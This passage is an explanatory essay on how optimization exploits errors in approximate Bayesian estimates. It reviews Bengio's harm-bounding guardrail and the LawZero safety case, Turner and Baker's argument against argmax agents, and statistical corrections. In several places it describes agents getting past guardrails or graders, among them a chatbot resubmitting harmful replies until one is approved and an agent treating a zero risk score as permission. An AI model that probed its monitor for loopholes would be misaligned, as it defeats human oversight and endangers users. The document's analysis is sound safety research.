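The 2026 forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* accepts both theorems but questions whether anyone could know that their assumptions hold. Verifying the main assumption, realizability, would require showing that one of the system's theories models the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm. The post argues that this is the same safety problem the bound was supposed to solve, so the guarantee and its main condition are circular. It also notes that the theorems require countably many theories and a well-defined notion of harm.

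Without realizability, the posterior may never converge, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes one theory more than 10^17 times as probable as the other. As the tosses continue, the favored theory keeps changing. If only one of the theories predicts harm from some action, the guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm will at times be near zero.

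The post says that the guarantee doesn't hold at all under misspecification. Bengio and colleagues describe a fallback for independent data, in which the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be close to the truth in its predictions of the data and still be wrong about harm, so the fallback doesn't restore the bound.

Bengio addresses the realizability problem by allowing every computer program as a theory. This also satisfies the countability condition and removes the need to check a particular world model. However, a complete theory of the world may be a very long program with a tiny prior probability, in which case α must be tiny too.

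These objections concern model error. Approximation can cause a similar failure even when the prior includes the true theory, because a network's approximate posterior may give that theory almost no probability.

### Missing modes, spurious modes and inaccurate probabilities

Exact updating over all programs is impossible in practice, so Bengio proposes amortized inference with a neural network. He divides the network's possible errors into three kinds:

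- **Missing modes:** the network misses a plausible theory. These are the missed hypotheses of earlier sections.
- **Spurious modes:** the network treats a wrong theory as plausible.
- **Inaccurate probabilities:** the network finds the right theories but gives them slightly wrong probabilities.

Bengio considers inaccurate probabilities manageable, because researchers can measure the inaccuracy through the training error and add a safety margin. He expects spurious modes mainly to make the guardrail too cautious. Training can also remove them, since the network can generate a spurious theory and check it against the data. He worries most about missing modes, because they can make the guardrail assign a very low probability of harm to a harmful action.

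Spurious modes can still make a guardrail underestimate risk. If the guardrail averages over theories, a spurious theory that predicts no harm and has half of the total probability will halve the estimated risk. It can also push a correct theory out of the set that the pessimistic rule keeps. With α = 0.08, that rule keeps the third theory in the earlier example, which has a probability of 0.1. The spurious theory would reduce that probability to 0.05, so the guardrail would drop the only theory that predicts serious harm.

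As with the variational approximation that missed 1% of the posterior, the network's samples don't reveal a missing mode. Suppose four theories have exact posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, but the network gives the first two 2/3 and 1/3 and almost never generates the others. The first two probabilities have the correct ratio, so a test on the theories that the network generates finds no error, although 40% of the posterior is missing.

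If only the third theory predicts that an action is deadly, the network estimates the risk as near zero, although the exact posterior probability is 0.3. Testing the third theory would expose the error at once, but something has to suggest that theory first. Bengio therefore proposes also drawing theories from a second, more exploratory model. He also wants the system to consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that humans have missed too. But most human theories describe only part of the world, and Bengio and colleagues list how to use such partial theories as another open problem.

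The pessimistic rule is more sensitive to missing modes than averaging is. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 0.001 predicts that harm is certain, and the others predict no harm. Leaving out that theory changes the average by 0.001 but the highest estimate from 1 to 0. Probabilities of harm lie between 0 and 1, so the earlier guarantee for bounded values limits the error of the average at every action. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, that limit is 0.07. This may be acceptable for a minor harm but is far too large for a catastrophe whose probability should stay below one in a million.

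No similar limit applies to the highest estimate. Bengio and colleagues say the set of theories to keep is much harder to approximate than the posterior. If α is 4 × 10^−32, even exact posterior sampling would typically need more than 10^31 draws to find a theory near the cutoff. The guardrail would have to search for pessimistic theories instead, and it would underestimate the risk if it stopped searching too early.

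### Using one posterior to propose and check actions

Bengio argues that one network should supply the posterior for both proposing and checking actions. A theory missing from the posterior would then be missing in both roles, so the agent could not base a plan on a danger that it predicted but the guardrail missed.

That removes one mismatch between the agent and its guardrail, but an action can still be harmful under the missing theory. In the four-theory example, both would treat the deadly action as safe. A search for better plans can make such harm more likely, as in the variational examples, by removing safeguards that matter only under the missing theory.

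A shared posterior also removes the chance that a separate guardrail would catch the mistake. Suppose an agent and a guardrail have separate posteriors, which independently miss a particular dangerous theory with probability 0.1 each. If the agent avoids every action its posterior identifies as dangerous, a harmful action can get through only when both posteriors miss the theory, which has probability 0.01. With a shared posterior, the probability is 0.1. If the agent is willing to cause harm, separate posteriors create a different risk, because with probability 0.09 the agent's posterior includes the dangerous theory and the guardrail's doesn't.

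### The Scientist AI with finite computation

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) includes the guardrail in its proposal for a *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates theories from an approximate posterior. A second network, the inference machine, learns from data simulated from these theories to answer questions such as how likely an action is to cause harm.

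Except in some avoidable special cases, only the exact probabilities optimize the training objective. Because the training data are simulated, more computing power can improve the answers without more real data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents this convergence to the exact probabilities as a central safety property. However, convergence in the limit does not determine how large the errors are in a network of a given size.

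The paper compares searching for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain help, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding every mountain. According to the paper, by early 2025 researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

Limited computation can also bias the posterior toward theories that take little computation to evaluate. A detailed theory may give high probability to only a few configurations of the world. If the approximation misses those configurations, it underestimates how well the theory explains the data. The paper gives this as a reason to use chemistry for large molecules instead of the equations of quantum physics. In a guardrail, the same bias could hide a danger that takes a lot of computation to simulate.

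The paper also describes how strong search against an overconfident world model can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Its remedy is to average over all plausible theories, which works only if the network finds them.

In July 2026 the Montreal nonprofit LawZero announced a formal safety case for this system. The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. A second network, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements that bear on a question, and the system averages over several sets of them.

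The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, increasing the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70. It uses the averaged probability of harm, with a conservative limit, instead of searching for the most pessimistic plausible theory.

The safety case doesn't show how to estimate the posterior accurately at this scale. It assumes that as training continues, the share of deployment questions with errors above a shrinking tolerance falls to zero. Developers who know the largest likely error can allow for it by setting a stricter threshold. For example, if the error is at most 0.2 percentage points, requiring an estimate below 0.8% keeps the exact probability of harm below 1%. But the paper leaves to future work how to measure errors from limited computing and how to approximate the posterior efficiently.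 Its safety theorem doesn't cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing.

The convergence assumption also allows large errors on rare questions, and the paper says that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some of them. The predictor also never represents a fully consistent probability distribution. This inconsistency weakens the argument for a shared posterior, because a theory could influence the network's answers when the network proposes actions but not when it checks them.

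### A separate agent that searches against the guardrail

A guardrail may also have to check an agent that was trained separately. Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask how to ensure that such an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The attacks on Bayesian neural networks show that an optimizer can find inputs where a posterior average is badly wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent and proposes extra computation at decision time.

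Even an agent that isn't looking for loopholes can misuse a low estimate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a language-model agent handling an appeal to restore a video. A risk predictor gave the agent's proposed action a score of zero. The agent took this as confirmation that it had met the procedural requirements, and went ahead.

The LawZero safety case relies on the idea that serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors, which training is unlikely to produce by accident. In its example, a guardrail checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, which could harm 100 users through 100 critical replies to each. If the guardrail wrongly approves any given harmful reply with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the chance that it approves all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. This is an illustration, and the paper's theorem doesn't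 assume independence.

Now suppose the chatbot can search, submitting up to 1,000 different harmful replies at each critical turn until the guardrail approves one. If the error rate is the same and errors are still independent, the chatbot gets a harmful reply approved at any given critical turn with probability 0.99996, and has about a 65% chance of doing so at all 10,000. The guardrail's errors don't need to be coordinated for the chatbot to succeed, because its search finds one at almost every turn. The safety case excludes adversarial queries and leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to later work.

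## Whether an agent would exploit errors in its own estimates

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that plans with its own value estimates would exploit errors in them. Unlike a chatbot that resubmits harmful replies until a guardrail approves one, such an agent is not trying to get past a separate evaluator. Some argue that any procedure that maximizes a flawed estimate selects for its errors, whatever the agent wants. Others argue that an agent that cares about actual value and knows its estimates are flawed has reason not to look for plans that merely score well.

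### Turner's argument against scoring every plan

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022) criticize two designs for AI systems. In one, an actor looks for plans that get high evaluations from a grader. In the other, an agent scores every possible plan with a fixed utility function and carries out the highest-scoring one (*argmax*). Their running example is an AI meant to make diamonds. If it instead aims for high evaluations, it will look for plans that fool the grader, because those get the highest evaluations.

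The grader can be the agent's own expected-utility calculation rather than a person or a separate machine. This calculation takes a sequence of actions and the agent's current beliefs and returns a predicted number of diamonds. The score is then m(a), and a plan that exploits the grader is one with a large e(a). The agent can raise its score without tampering with anything physical, because the function already contains errors that a wide enough search will find.

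Turner and Baker illustrate the difference between value and evaluation with two versions of a schoolboy. *Value-child* cares about working hard, while *evaluation-child* cares about finding plans that his mental model of his mother would rate highly. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model slightly overrates plans that involve being near the teacher, and evaluation-child starts to spend time near him. Once evaluation-child is much smarter, he may discover that some pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes the model return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, after which his behavior has nothing to do with hard work.

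A more careful grader may not help. In one of their examples, simulated humans think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce. The search covers exponentially many plans, so some sequence of commands will impair the judgment of the humans who read it and make them return a huge number. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his tools, and return an error code if he still couldn't evaluate the plan safely. Turner answered that any procedure would still be open to attack unless it was a perfectly robust function from plans to grades.

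Turner accepts that the problem can be more or less severe. Someone who chooses among three research projects while in a bad mood may pass over the best one, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal. He objects to searching over all plans, which makes the optimizer's curse as strong as possible.

### An agent that chooses how to search

Turner's alternative is an agent more like value-child, whose values influence what it thinks about next as well as what it does. In his sketch, the agent starts with a plan to do nothing. A generative model suggests five changes to the plan, and the agent adopts the first one it expects to lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no improvement.

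The agent also treats thinking as an action with consequences. If it considered simulating a manipulative superintelligence, it would predict that the superintelligence would fool it and leave it with fewer diamonds, so it would spend its time on better ways to synthesize them instead. Charles Foster made a similar point in the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. An agent that runs argmax predicts the results of carrying out each plan, but not the results of using a particular method to generate plans. If it predicted those too, it would conclude that scoring every plan and taking the maximum would produce a plan that its own grader overrates.

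A toy calculation shows what the agent gains by asking. It scores K plans and takes the one with the highest score. Ordinary plans have values that follow a standard normal distribution, and the agent scores them exactly. But one plan in 1,000 is defective, with a score of 10 and an exact value of −10. The chosen plan then has these average values:

| Plans considered | Agent takes the highest score | Agent ignores defective plans |
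|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| 35 | 1.69 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 1.32 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | −5.13 | 3.24 |

An agent that knows how common defective plans are, but can't recognize them, does best to stop after considering about 35 plans. So caring about value gives it a reason to search less widely. But an agent that could recognize defective plans would get almost twice as much value by considering 1,000.

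### Replies to Turner

Dai asked whether such an agent isn't still maximizing over the plans it hasn't ruled out. Turner answered that he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that the risk depends on how likely one of them is to fool him. Dai objected that people plan this way and still invent cults and crazy ideologies. He added that an AI as capable as a human society might have to search as much as the whole society does.

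The total number of plans considered matters even when each person considers only a few at a time. If one plan in a billion is badly overrated, someone who considers three plans at a time will almost never come across one, but eight billion people who each consider 100 plans a day will together come across nearly 300,000 a year.

Dai also worried that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose a fair competition with one that does. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches every plan must also spend effort protecting its evaluator from its own search.

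Other commenters debated whether sampling plans really differs from maximizing. One compared the brain to an image generator, which starts with a model of plausible pictures and steers it toward a description. Another argued that this amounts to maximization with a penalty. Let p be the distribution of plans that the agent would ordinarily think of, and let u(x) be the score of plan x. The distribution π that maximizes

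E_π[u(x)] − KL(π‖p)

gives each plan a probability proportional to p(x)·exp(u(x)), so the agent gains from high scores and pays for departing from its usual plans.

The penalty protects the agent only against moderate errors. Suppose ordinary plans all score about 0, and a defective plan has a probability of 10^−12 under p. If the defective plan scores 10, an agent sampling from π picks it with a probability of about 2 × 10^−8. If it scores 40, that probability exceeds 99.999%. The agent would choose a blackboard pattern that scores 10 million as surely as an agent that runs argmax would.

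Another objection is that Turner's sketch looks like ordinary optimization of an evaluation, since the loop keeps changing the plan as long as the predicted number of diamonds goes up. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition that would separate the two kinds of agent. He thought the difference lay partly in the generative model, because an agent tends to think of plans about whatever it has learned from doing, whether that was making diamonds or raising a score. His critic replied that any safety would then come from the agent's training history, which Turner's comparison of the two designs had left out.

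Critics also asked whose standard determines what counts as an error. If people accidentally reward an AI for making pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the world with clear quartz, which is not a mistake by its own standard. This is model error, since a perfect calculation would recommend the same plan. An agent that cares about what it values has a reason to reduce e(a), but no reason to correct the values themselves.

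### Targeting errors and meeting them by selection

*On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, a comment on the explanatory website Arbital, distinguishes two ways a search can go wrong. An adversarial example requires a flexible input with many dimensions, which the optimizer can shape until the evaluator scores it highly. The winner's curse, another name for the optimizer's curse, requires only many options with noisy estimates.

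An agent can find errors in its own estimates without wanting to. Suppose that one plan in 10^12 is defective. An agent that considers a million random plans has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a defective one. An optimizer that follows the slope of the score, as attacks on image classifiers do, may find one in a few hundred steps, even though it isn't designed to look for errors. Evaluation-child goes further and studies the evaluator to work out which inputs would fool it.

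Caring about value removes the motive to search for errors as evaluation-child does. It doesn't directly affect which errors turn up by chance or by slope-following, since these depend only on the scores. One commenter imagined value-child reading about neurosurgery, deciding that an operation would make him more hardworking, asking a friend to perform it, and dying. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake, but claimed that he would not be looking for one.

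This claim is plausible, but it concerns only how often an agent encounters large errors. The decision loss from a chosen plan does not depend on the agent's motive. A well-meaning agent with a very efficient optimizer may do worse than an agent that tries to fool its evaluator but searches clumsily.

### Treating a calculation as evidence

Besides choosing how widely to search, a Bayesian agent can treat the output of a calculation as evidence about μ(a), just as Smith and Winkler's analyst treats an estimate as evidence about the true value. Let C stand for the results of all its calculations, and let the agent rank actions by

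M(a) = E[μ(a) | C].

The earlier proof for exact posterior means also applies with C in place of the data, so the agent expects no disappointment however many actions it compares. In the toy example, an ordinary plan scores 9 or more only about once in 10^19, so a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a defective plan. The agent assigns that plan a value of −10 and can safely search all 1,000 plans.

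One difficulty is that standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, and μ(a) follows from the prior, the likelihood and the data. The statistician I. J. Good dropped this requirement and used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking alone. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but a player might reasonably give a forced win a probability of 0.7, and then 0.9 after examining more moves.

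Good also distinguished ordinary maximization of expected utility from *type II rationality*, which takes into account the time and effort spent thinking. For example, suppose that one action in 1,000 is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing. A program gives a score of 10 to all the valuable actions and to one in 100 of the worthless ones. An action with a score of 10 then has only a 9.1% chance of being valuable, so its expected value is 0.91, and the agent should prefer a safe action worth 1. A further calculation that showed whether the action was valuable would raise the agent's expected value from 1 to 1.82. A type II agent would therefore do the calculation if the time and effort it took were worth less than 0.82.

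### Bayesian quadrature

*Probabilistic numerics* applies the same idea to the methods computers use for integrals, equations and similar problems. Each method returns a probability distribution for the answer instead of a single number. Persi Diaconis traced this approach to Henri Poincaré in *Bayesian Numerical Analysis* (1988), and Anthony O'Hagan developed *Bayesian quadrature*, the version for integrals, around the same time.

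When the unknown θ is continuous, μ(a) is the integral of the action's value v(a, θ) over the posterior. Bayesian quadrature starts with a Gaussian process prior for v as a function of θ, calculates v at a few values of θ, and updates the prior on those values, which gives a normal distribution for μ(a).

In a simple case, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The prior for v is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over any interval has a variance equal to the interval's length. The agent calculates v at n + 1 evenly spaced points, including both ends. The trapezoidal rule, which joins neighboring points with straight lines, then gives its best estimate of the integral. In each interval, the path's deviation from the line adds 1/(12n³) to the variance of the integral, for a total of 1/(12n²), or a standard deviation of about 0.29/n. This error shrinks faster than the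 1/√N error of Monte Carlo because the method uses what the agent believes about how v varies between the points.

O'Hagan criticized Monte Carlo estimates for ignoring where the draws fall. For example, when seven of the clinic's ten draws were "works", it estimated the new drug's value at 5.8 instead of 3. But after drawing each hypothesis once, the clinic already knew the drug's value under both. Prior times likelihood is the same for both hypotheses, so it could have weighted the two values equally and got exactly 3.

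Bayesian quadrature can also produce an estimate that is far off but has a small standard deviation. Suppose an action is worth 1 at every θ except between 0.42 and 0.44, where it is worth −1,000. With n = 10, all 11 calculations return 1. The agent concludes that μ(a) is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.029, but the exact value is about −19, nearly 700 standard deviations lower. The standard deviation depends on the prior and the spacing of the points, not on the values the agent finds. A Brownian prior gives such a narrow drop almost no probability.

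The agent's beliefs about the world are correct in this example, but it goes wrong because it has the wrong prior for its own calculation. Treating calculations as evidence therefore brings back something like model error, this time in the agent's beliefs about its calculations.

### Testing the regress

The AI Safety Camp team argued that its second-level Goodhart's law leads to a regress, because an agent's belief about its own approximation is also an approximation, with a Goodhart problem at the next level up. The team doubted that extra levels would help, because an agent that could improve its belief by reflecting on it must have calculated it badly in the first place. Turner and Baker raise a related objection to Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is that a wide search will tend to find any large flaw in the prior or the estimated variances.

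No level of the regress is exact, but the errors may still shrink from one level to the next. For example, √2 can be approximated by starting with x = 1.5 and repeatedly replacing x with the average of x and 2/x. The first three values have errors of 0.086, 0.0025 and 0.000002. The process never reaches √2, but after two steps the error is too small to matter for most purposes.

An agent's corrections can work the same way. Let ε_k be the largest error for any action after k levels of correction, so that the decision loss is at most 2ε_k. If every level halves the largest error, ten levels divide this bound by 1,024. The bound does not change if the corrections reduce the errors for most actions but not the largest error.

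The program with false scores of 10 shows both possibilities. Suppose it gives this score to one worthless action in 100, but the agent thinks the rate is one in 200. The agent then values an action with this score at 1.67 instead of 0.91. It wrongly prefers that action to the safe one, but loses only 0.09 by doing so. Its estimate is too high by 0.76, compared with 9.09 if it had taken the score at face value. If the agent instead thinks the rate is one in 10,000, it values the action at 9.09 and has corrected very little of the error.

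Good had encountered the same regress in statistics, where he used probabilities of probabilities. He accepted that these probabilities become vaguer at higher levels, but hoped the vagueness would matter less there. Whether it matters less depends on what information each level adds.

The clinic can learn from ten new draws but not from reconsidering the same ten. The team's doubts are therefore justified for an agent that adds levels of belief without new calculations. Each level has a basis for correcting the one below if it uses independent draws, a more accurate method or a proven limit on the error.

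The new information must also cover the actions the search will choose. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 actions at random and finds no large errors. It can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all actions have one. Among a million actions, that still allows almost 3,000, and a search for the highest score will favor them if the errors raise their scores. A limit on the error that holds at every action, such as the one Burt and colleagues proved for Gaussian processes, doesn't have this weakness.

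### A hypothesis missing from every level

Some errors don't shrink at all, because each level omits the same thing as the level below it. In the earlier variational example, a stake of s is worth s(1 + θ/50), and the approximation misses the 1% of the posterior where θ is near −10,000. The agent therefore picks the largest stake, S, and overestimates its value by 2S.

As before, checking the approximation against its own draws reveals no error, so the agent makes no correction. At the next level, it finds that its past corrections were all zero and becomes more confident in its method. The overestimate is still 2S after any number of levels, because every check uses hypotheses from the same approximation.

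The agent could instead reserve some probability for hypotheses it hasn't thought of. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a reserve of 1% changes any estimate by at most 0.01 and is enough to cover the missing part. When the agent chooses a stake, it must also guess how bad the unknown hypotheses are. If it assumes that θ would be −100 under them, the estimated value of a stake of s falls only from s to 0.98s, and the agent still stakes everything. It would stop only if it assumed a θ below −5,000, and its calculations give it no reason to choose such a number.

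A different source of hypotheses, like the second, more exploratory model that Bengio suggested for his guardrail, could end the repetition. One proposal close enough to −10,000 would reveal the missing part. But if θ has many dimensions, the agent may never make such a proposal.

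## Ways to limit the damage: rechecking, shrinking, calibrating and searching less

An agent that can't find and remove every large error can still limit the harm they do. It can recheck its choice with new calculations, correct its estimates downward, test them on the kinds of decision it faces, or search less. As with the regress of beliefs about beliefs, a remedy works only if it uses information the original calculation lacked.

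### Rechecking the chosen action

When a million actions have equal posterior means and the agent estimates each from 100 draws with σ = 1, the highest estimate is about 0.49 too high on average. The agent can take 100 fresh draws for the action it chose. These draws did not affect the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of μ(â), with a standard deviation of 0.1.

A planner can safely use the fresh estimate to set a budget, but the estimate doesn't improve the chosen action. To benefit from a low fresh estimate, the agent must be willing to switch to another action, and the bias returns if it uses the new results to keep searching. Suppose 100 shortlisted actions are all worth 0 and a safe action is worth 0.2. The agent rechecks the shortlisted actions one at a time, with 100 fresh draws each, until one scores above 0.2. Each has a 2.3% chance of doing so by luck, so the chance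 that at least one does is 90%. The agent then takes that action instead of the safe one and loses 0.2, and its new estimate is more than 0.2 too high.

An unbiased recheck can also miss a rare disaster. For one of the thousand gambles described earlier, 1,000 fresh draws would miss the bad hypothesis again 37% of the time.

### Dividing draws between search and evaluation

The agent can also recheck a whole shortlist. In one example, 1,000 actions have exact posterior means that follow a standard normal distribution, each draw has a standard deviation of 10, and the agent can take 100,000 draws in total. It first takes the same number of draws for every action and keeps the ten with the highest estimates. It then divides the remaining draws equally among those ten and picks the one with the highest second-round average.

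| Share of draws used for the first scan | Average exact value of the chosen action | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 0.19 |
| 100%, with no second round | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The best of the thousand actions is worth 3.2 on average. Too brief a first scan leaves many of the best actions off the shortlist, but if the agent uses all its draws on the scan, it can't tell which of the top actions are good and which only scored well by chance. Saving a tenth of the draws for the shortlist recovers most of the lost value. A small overestimate remains because the agent still picks the highest of ten noisy averages. A third set of draws for the chosen action would give an unbiased estimate of its value.

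### When a new estimate repeats the old error

Fresh draws remove the bias only if they come from the exact posterior. If the agent draws again from a variational approximation, or trains a second network of the same kind, the new estimate may be wrong in the same way as the first.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this for models that researchers fit to data. In a simple version of their example, a treatment has a dose between 0 and 1. Its benefit rises in a straight line to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A researcher with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. The line's mean squared error is only 0.003, but its highest prediction is a benefit of 0.995 at a dose of 1, where the real benefit is 0. Choosing the dose with half the data and evaluating it with the other half doesn't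 help, because both halves give the same line.

This is model error, since a straight line can't represent the true curve. In the other example, the model can represent the truth. The outcome depends on a personal trait, and the researcher wants to know whether the trait's effect differs by location. Almost everyone in the data went to the same location, so the data determine only the sum b of the trait's general effect and its location-specific effect. Ridge regression, which favors small coefficients, assigns b/2 to each. It therefore predicts a gain of about 0.2b from sorting people between locations, when the true gain is zero.

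The example is consistent with the proof that exact posterior means lead to no expected disappointment, even though a ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior centered on zero. The proof averages over every truth the prior allows, and the example considers only one of them. If the whole effect were location-specific, the same estimate would be about 0.2b too low, and the prior makes that case as likely as the one in the example.

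Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees in 43 locations, designing the simulation so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. Using 33,000 past cases, a method from an earlier study still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Evaluating the assignments with models fitted to resampled data reduced the false gains for some types of model but not for others.

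The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can produce large estimated gains when there are none, but it doesn't show that the real programs failed. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, the earlier study's team produced estimates that don't rely on a predictive model, to establish the gains more rigorously. The problem is common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those used exactly the same model for optimization and evaluation.

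### Shrinking the estimates

An agent can correct an overestimate without any new draws if it knows how large its errors usually are. Suppose the exact posterior means vary across actions with variance τ² around zero, and the calculation adds independent noise of variance s². The estimates then have variance τ² + s², and their covariance with the exact means is τ². If everything is normally distributed, the expected value of μ(a) given m(a) is

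M(a) = m(a) · τ²/(τ² + s²).

This is Smith and Winkler's remedy, with the exact posterior mean in place of the true value. In the last row of the table above, τ² and s² are both 1, and the highest estimate averages 4.6. Halving it gives 2.3, the chosen action's average value.

Halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking, so the agent still picks an action worth 2.3, when it could have found one worth 2.9 by rechecking a shortlist.

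In practice, the agent has to estimate both variances. It can estimate s² from the spread of an action's draws, and τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of the estimates across actions. This fails when the draws miss an important hypothesis. If a gamble pays 1 in every draw, the measured noise is zero, so the multiplier is τ²/τ² = 1 and the estimate stays at 1 even though the exact value is about −9.

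Pooling the noise estimates across similar actions can help. The draws include the large loss for some of the thousand gambles, so an agent that knew the gambles were alike could infer the true noise level and shrink its estimates for all of them to about −9. But pooling reveals nothing if a variational approximation gives the same hypothesis almost no probability for every action.

The formula also works better for normally distributed errors than for rare, large ones. In the earlier example where one plan in 1,000 is defective, the errors have a variance of about 0.4, so the formula multiplies every score by about 0.7. The defective plan's score falls from 10 to about 7, but it is still the highest score.

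### Correcting for limited data

*Optimizer's Information Criterion*, the paper by Iyengar and colleagues, gives a correction for a decision-maker who has n observations from an unknown distribution and can't get more. Each observation pulls the decision slightly toward whatever would have been best for that observation. The decision therefore looks better on those observations than it will on new ones. Let h(x, ξ) be the cost of decision x when the outcome is ξ. When the decision-maker minimizes the average cost over the sample and x is a single unconstrained number, the average cost in the sample is too low by about

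E[h′²] / (n · E[h″]),

where h′ and h″ are the first and second derivatives of the cost with respect to x, taken at the best decision. The criterion estimates this quantity from the sample and adds it to the average cost.

For example, let the cost be (x − ξ)², where ξ has variance 1. The sample mean minimizes the average cost on the sample. With 100 observations, its cost averages 0.99 on the sample and 1.01 on new outcomes. The first derivative is 2(x − ξ), whose square averages 4, and the second derivative is 2, so the formula gives 4/(100 × 2) = 0.02, which is exactly the difference between the two costs. If the decision consists of 40 such numbers, the correction is 0.8.

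Iyengar and colleagues tested the criterion on their 40-dimensional portfolio problem. They chose the portfolio with the best worst-case performance over all distributions within some distance of the sample, and used the criterion to select the parameter ρ that scales this distance. The uncorrected average was best at ρ = 0, which means ignoring other distributions. The corrected estimate was best at ρ = 1, the true best value. Leave-one-out cross-validation performs similarly but requires solving the optimization problem again for each observation.

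The correction removes the bias, up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n, but not the random error. In the example with a single number, the cost on the sample has a standard deviation of about 0.14, seven times the bias. The method also needs a cost that varies smoothly with the decision, so it doesn't apply directly to a list of unrelated actions. Because it estimates the derivatives from the sample, it can't account for disasters missing from the sample.

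The same formula would work for an agent's own posterior draws, where the error comes from limited computation. The main benefit would be that the agent wouldn't have to set aside draws for rechecking.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that correcting an ineffective policy's estimated value can't produce a better policy. They propose choosing a policy partly by how likely its improvement is to pass a later statistical test. The test uses data from people who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy would give them, and weights each person by the inverse of the probability of receiving that treatment. If the old policy treated one person in ten at random, a test of a new policy that treats everyone can use only a tenth of the data.

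The policy with the highest expected test score makes small changes to the old policy and still assigns many treatments at random. Policies with larger expected gains have lower expected test scores. The method therefore limits the search by favoring policies close to one with known results.

### Calibrating for a class of decisions

An estimate can be wrong for individual cases and still lead to good decisions if its errors cancel among the cases where the agent acts on it. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turned this idea into a condition called *decision calibration*. Let p̂ be the predicted probabilities for a case, Ŷ an outcome drawn from p̂, and Y the real outcome. A decision rule δ uses p̂ to choose an action, and ℓ is the loss from an outcome and an action. The predictions are decision calibrated for a class of losses and rules if, for every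 loss and rule in the class,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))],

where both averages are over all cases. In other words, the loss that a decision-maker expects from following the rule equals the average loss that actually results.

For example, suppose a clinic's new drug is worth 10 if it works for a patient and −4 if it doesn't, and its old drug is worth 2. Half of the patients have a predicted probability of 0.6 that the new drug works, and half have one of 0.8. The true probability is 0.7 for everyone. The clinic gives all of them the new drug and correctly expects an average benefit of 5.8, so the predictions are calibrated for its decision rule even though each one is wrong. Another clinic has the same new drug and predictions, but its old drug is worth 6.5. It gives the new drug only to patients with a prediction of 0.8 and expects an average benefit of 7.2 from it but gets 5.8, so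 the predictions are not calibrated for its rule.

If the condition holds for a class of losses and the rules that are optimal for them, each rule's real loss equals its predicted loss. A decision-maker whose loss is in the class therefore can't do better by switching from the rule with the lowest predicted loss to another of these rules.

The number of samples needed to make this hold for every loss function grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues reduce this number by allowing at most K actions. Any rule that minimizes expected loss then divides the possible predictions into K regions with straight boundaries. Their algorithm searches for the division where predictions and outcomes differ most on average, shifts the predictions in each region to remove the difference, and repeats. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in K, and it takes at most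 a constant times K/ε² rounds, where ε is the permitted error relative to the size of the losses.

With ε = 0.1 and the constant left out, that is 300 rounds for three actions and 10^8 for a million. Decision calibration therefore scales much worse to very large searches than posterior sampling, which needs only logarithmically more draws. Finding the worst division is also hard. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, although the number of samples is manageable. Zhao and colleagues search for the worst division approximately, using gradient descent.

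They tested it on images of skin lesions in seven categories. Before recalibration, a hospital deciding whether to treat each patient would usually have suffered a much greater loss than it expected. Afterward, the actual and expected losses nearly matched. In a test with three actions and 500 random loss functions, the algorithm converged in about five rounds and slightly reduced the actual losses. With 1,000 categories of ordinary images, the benefits were smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting.

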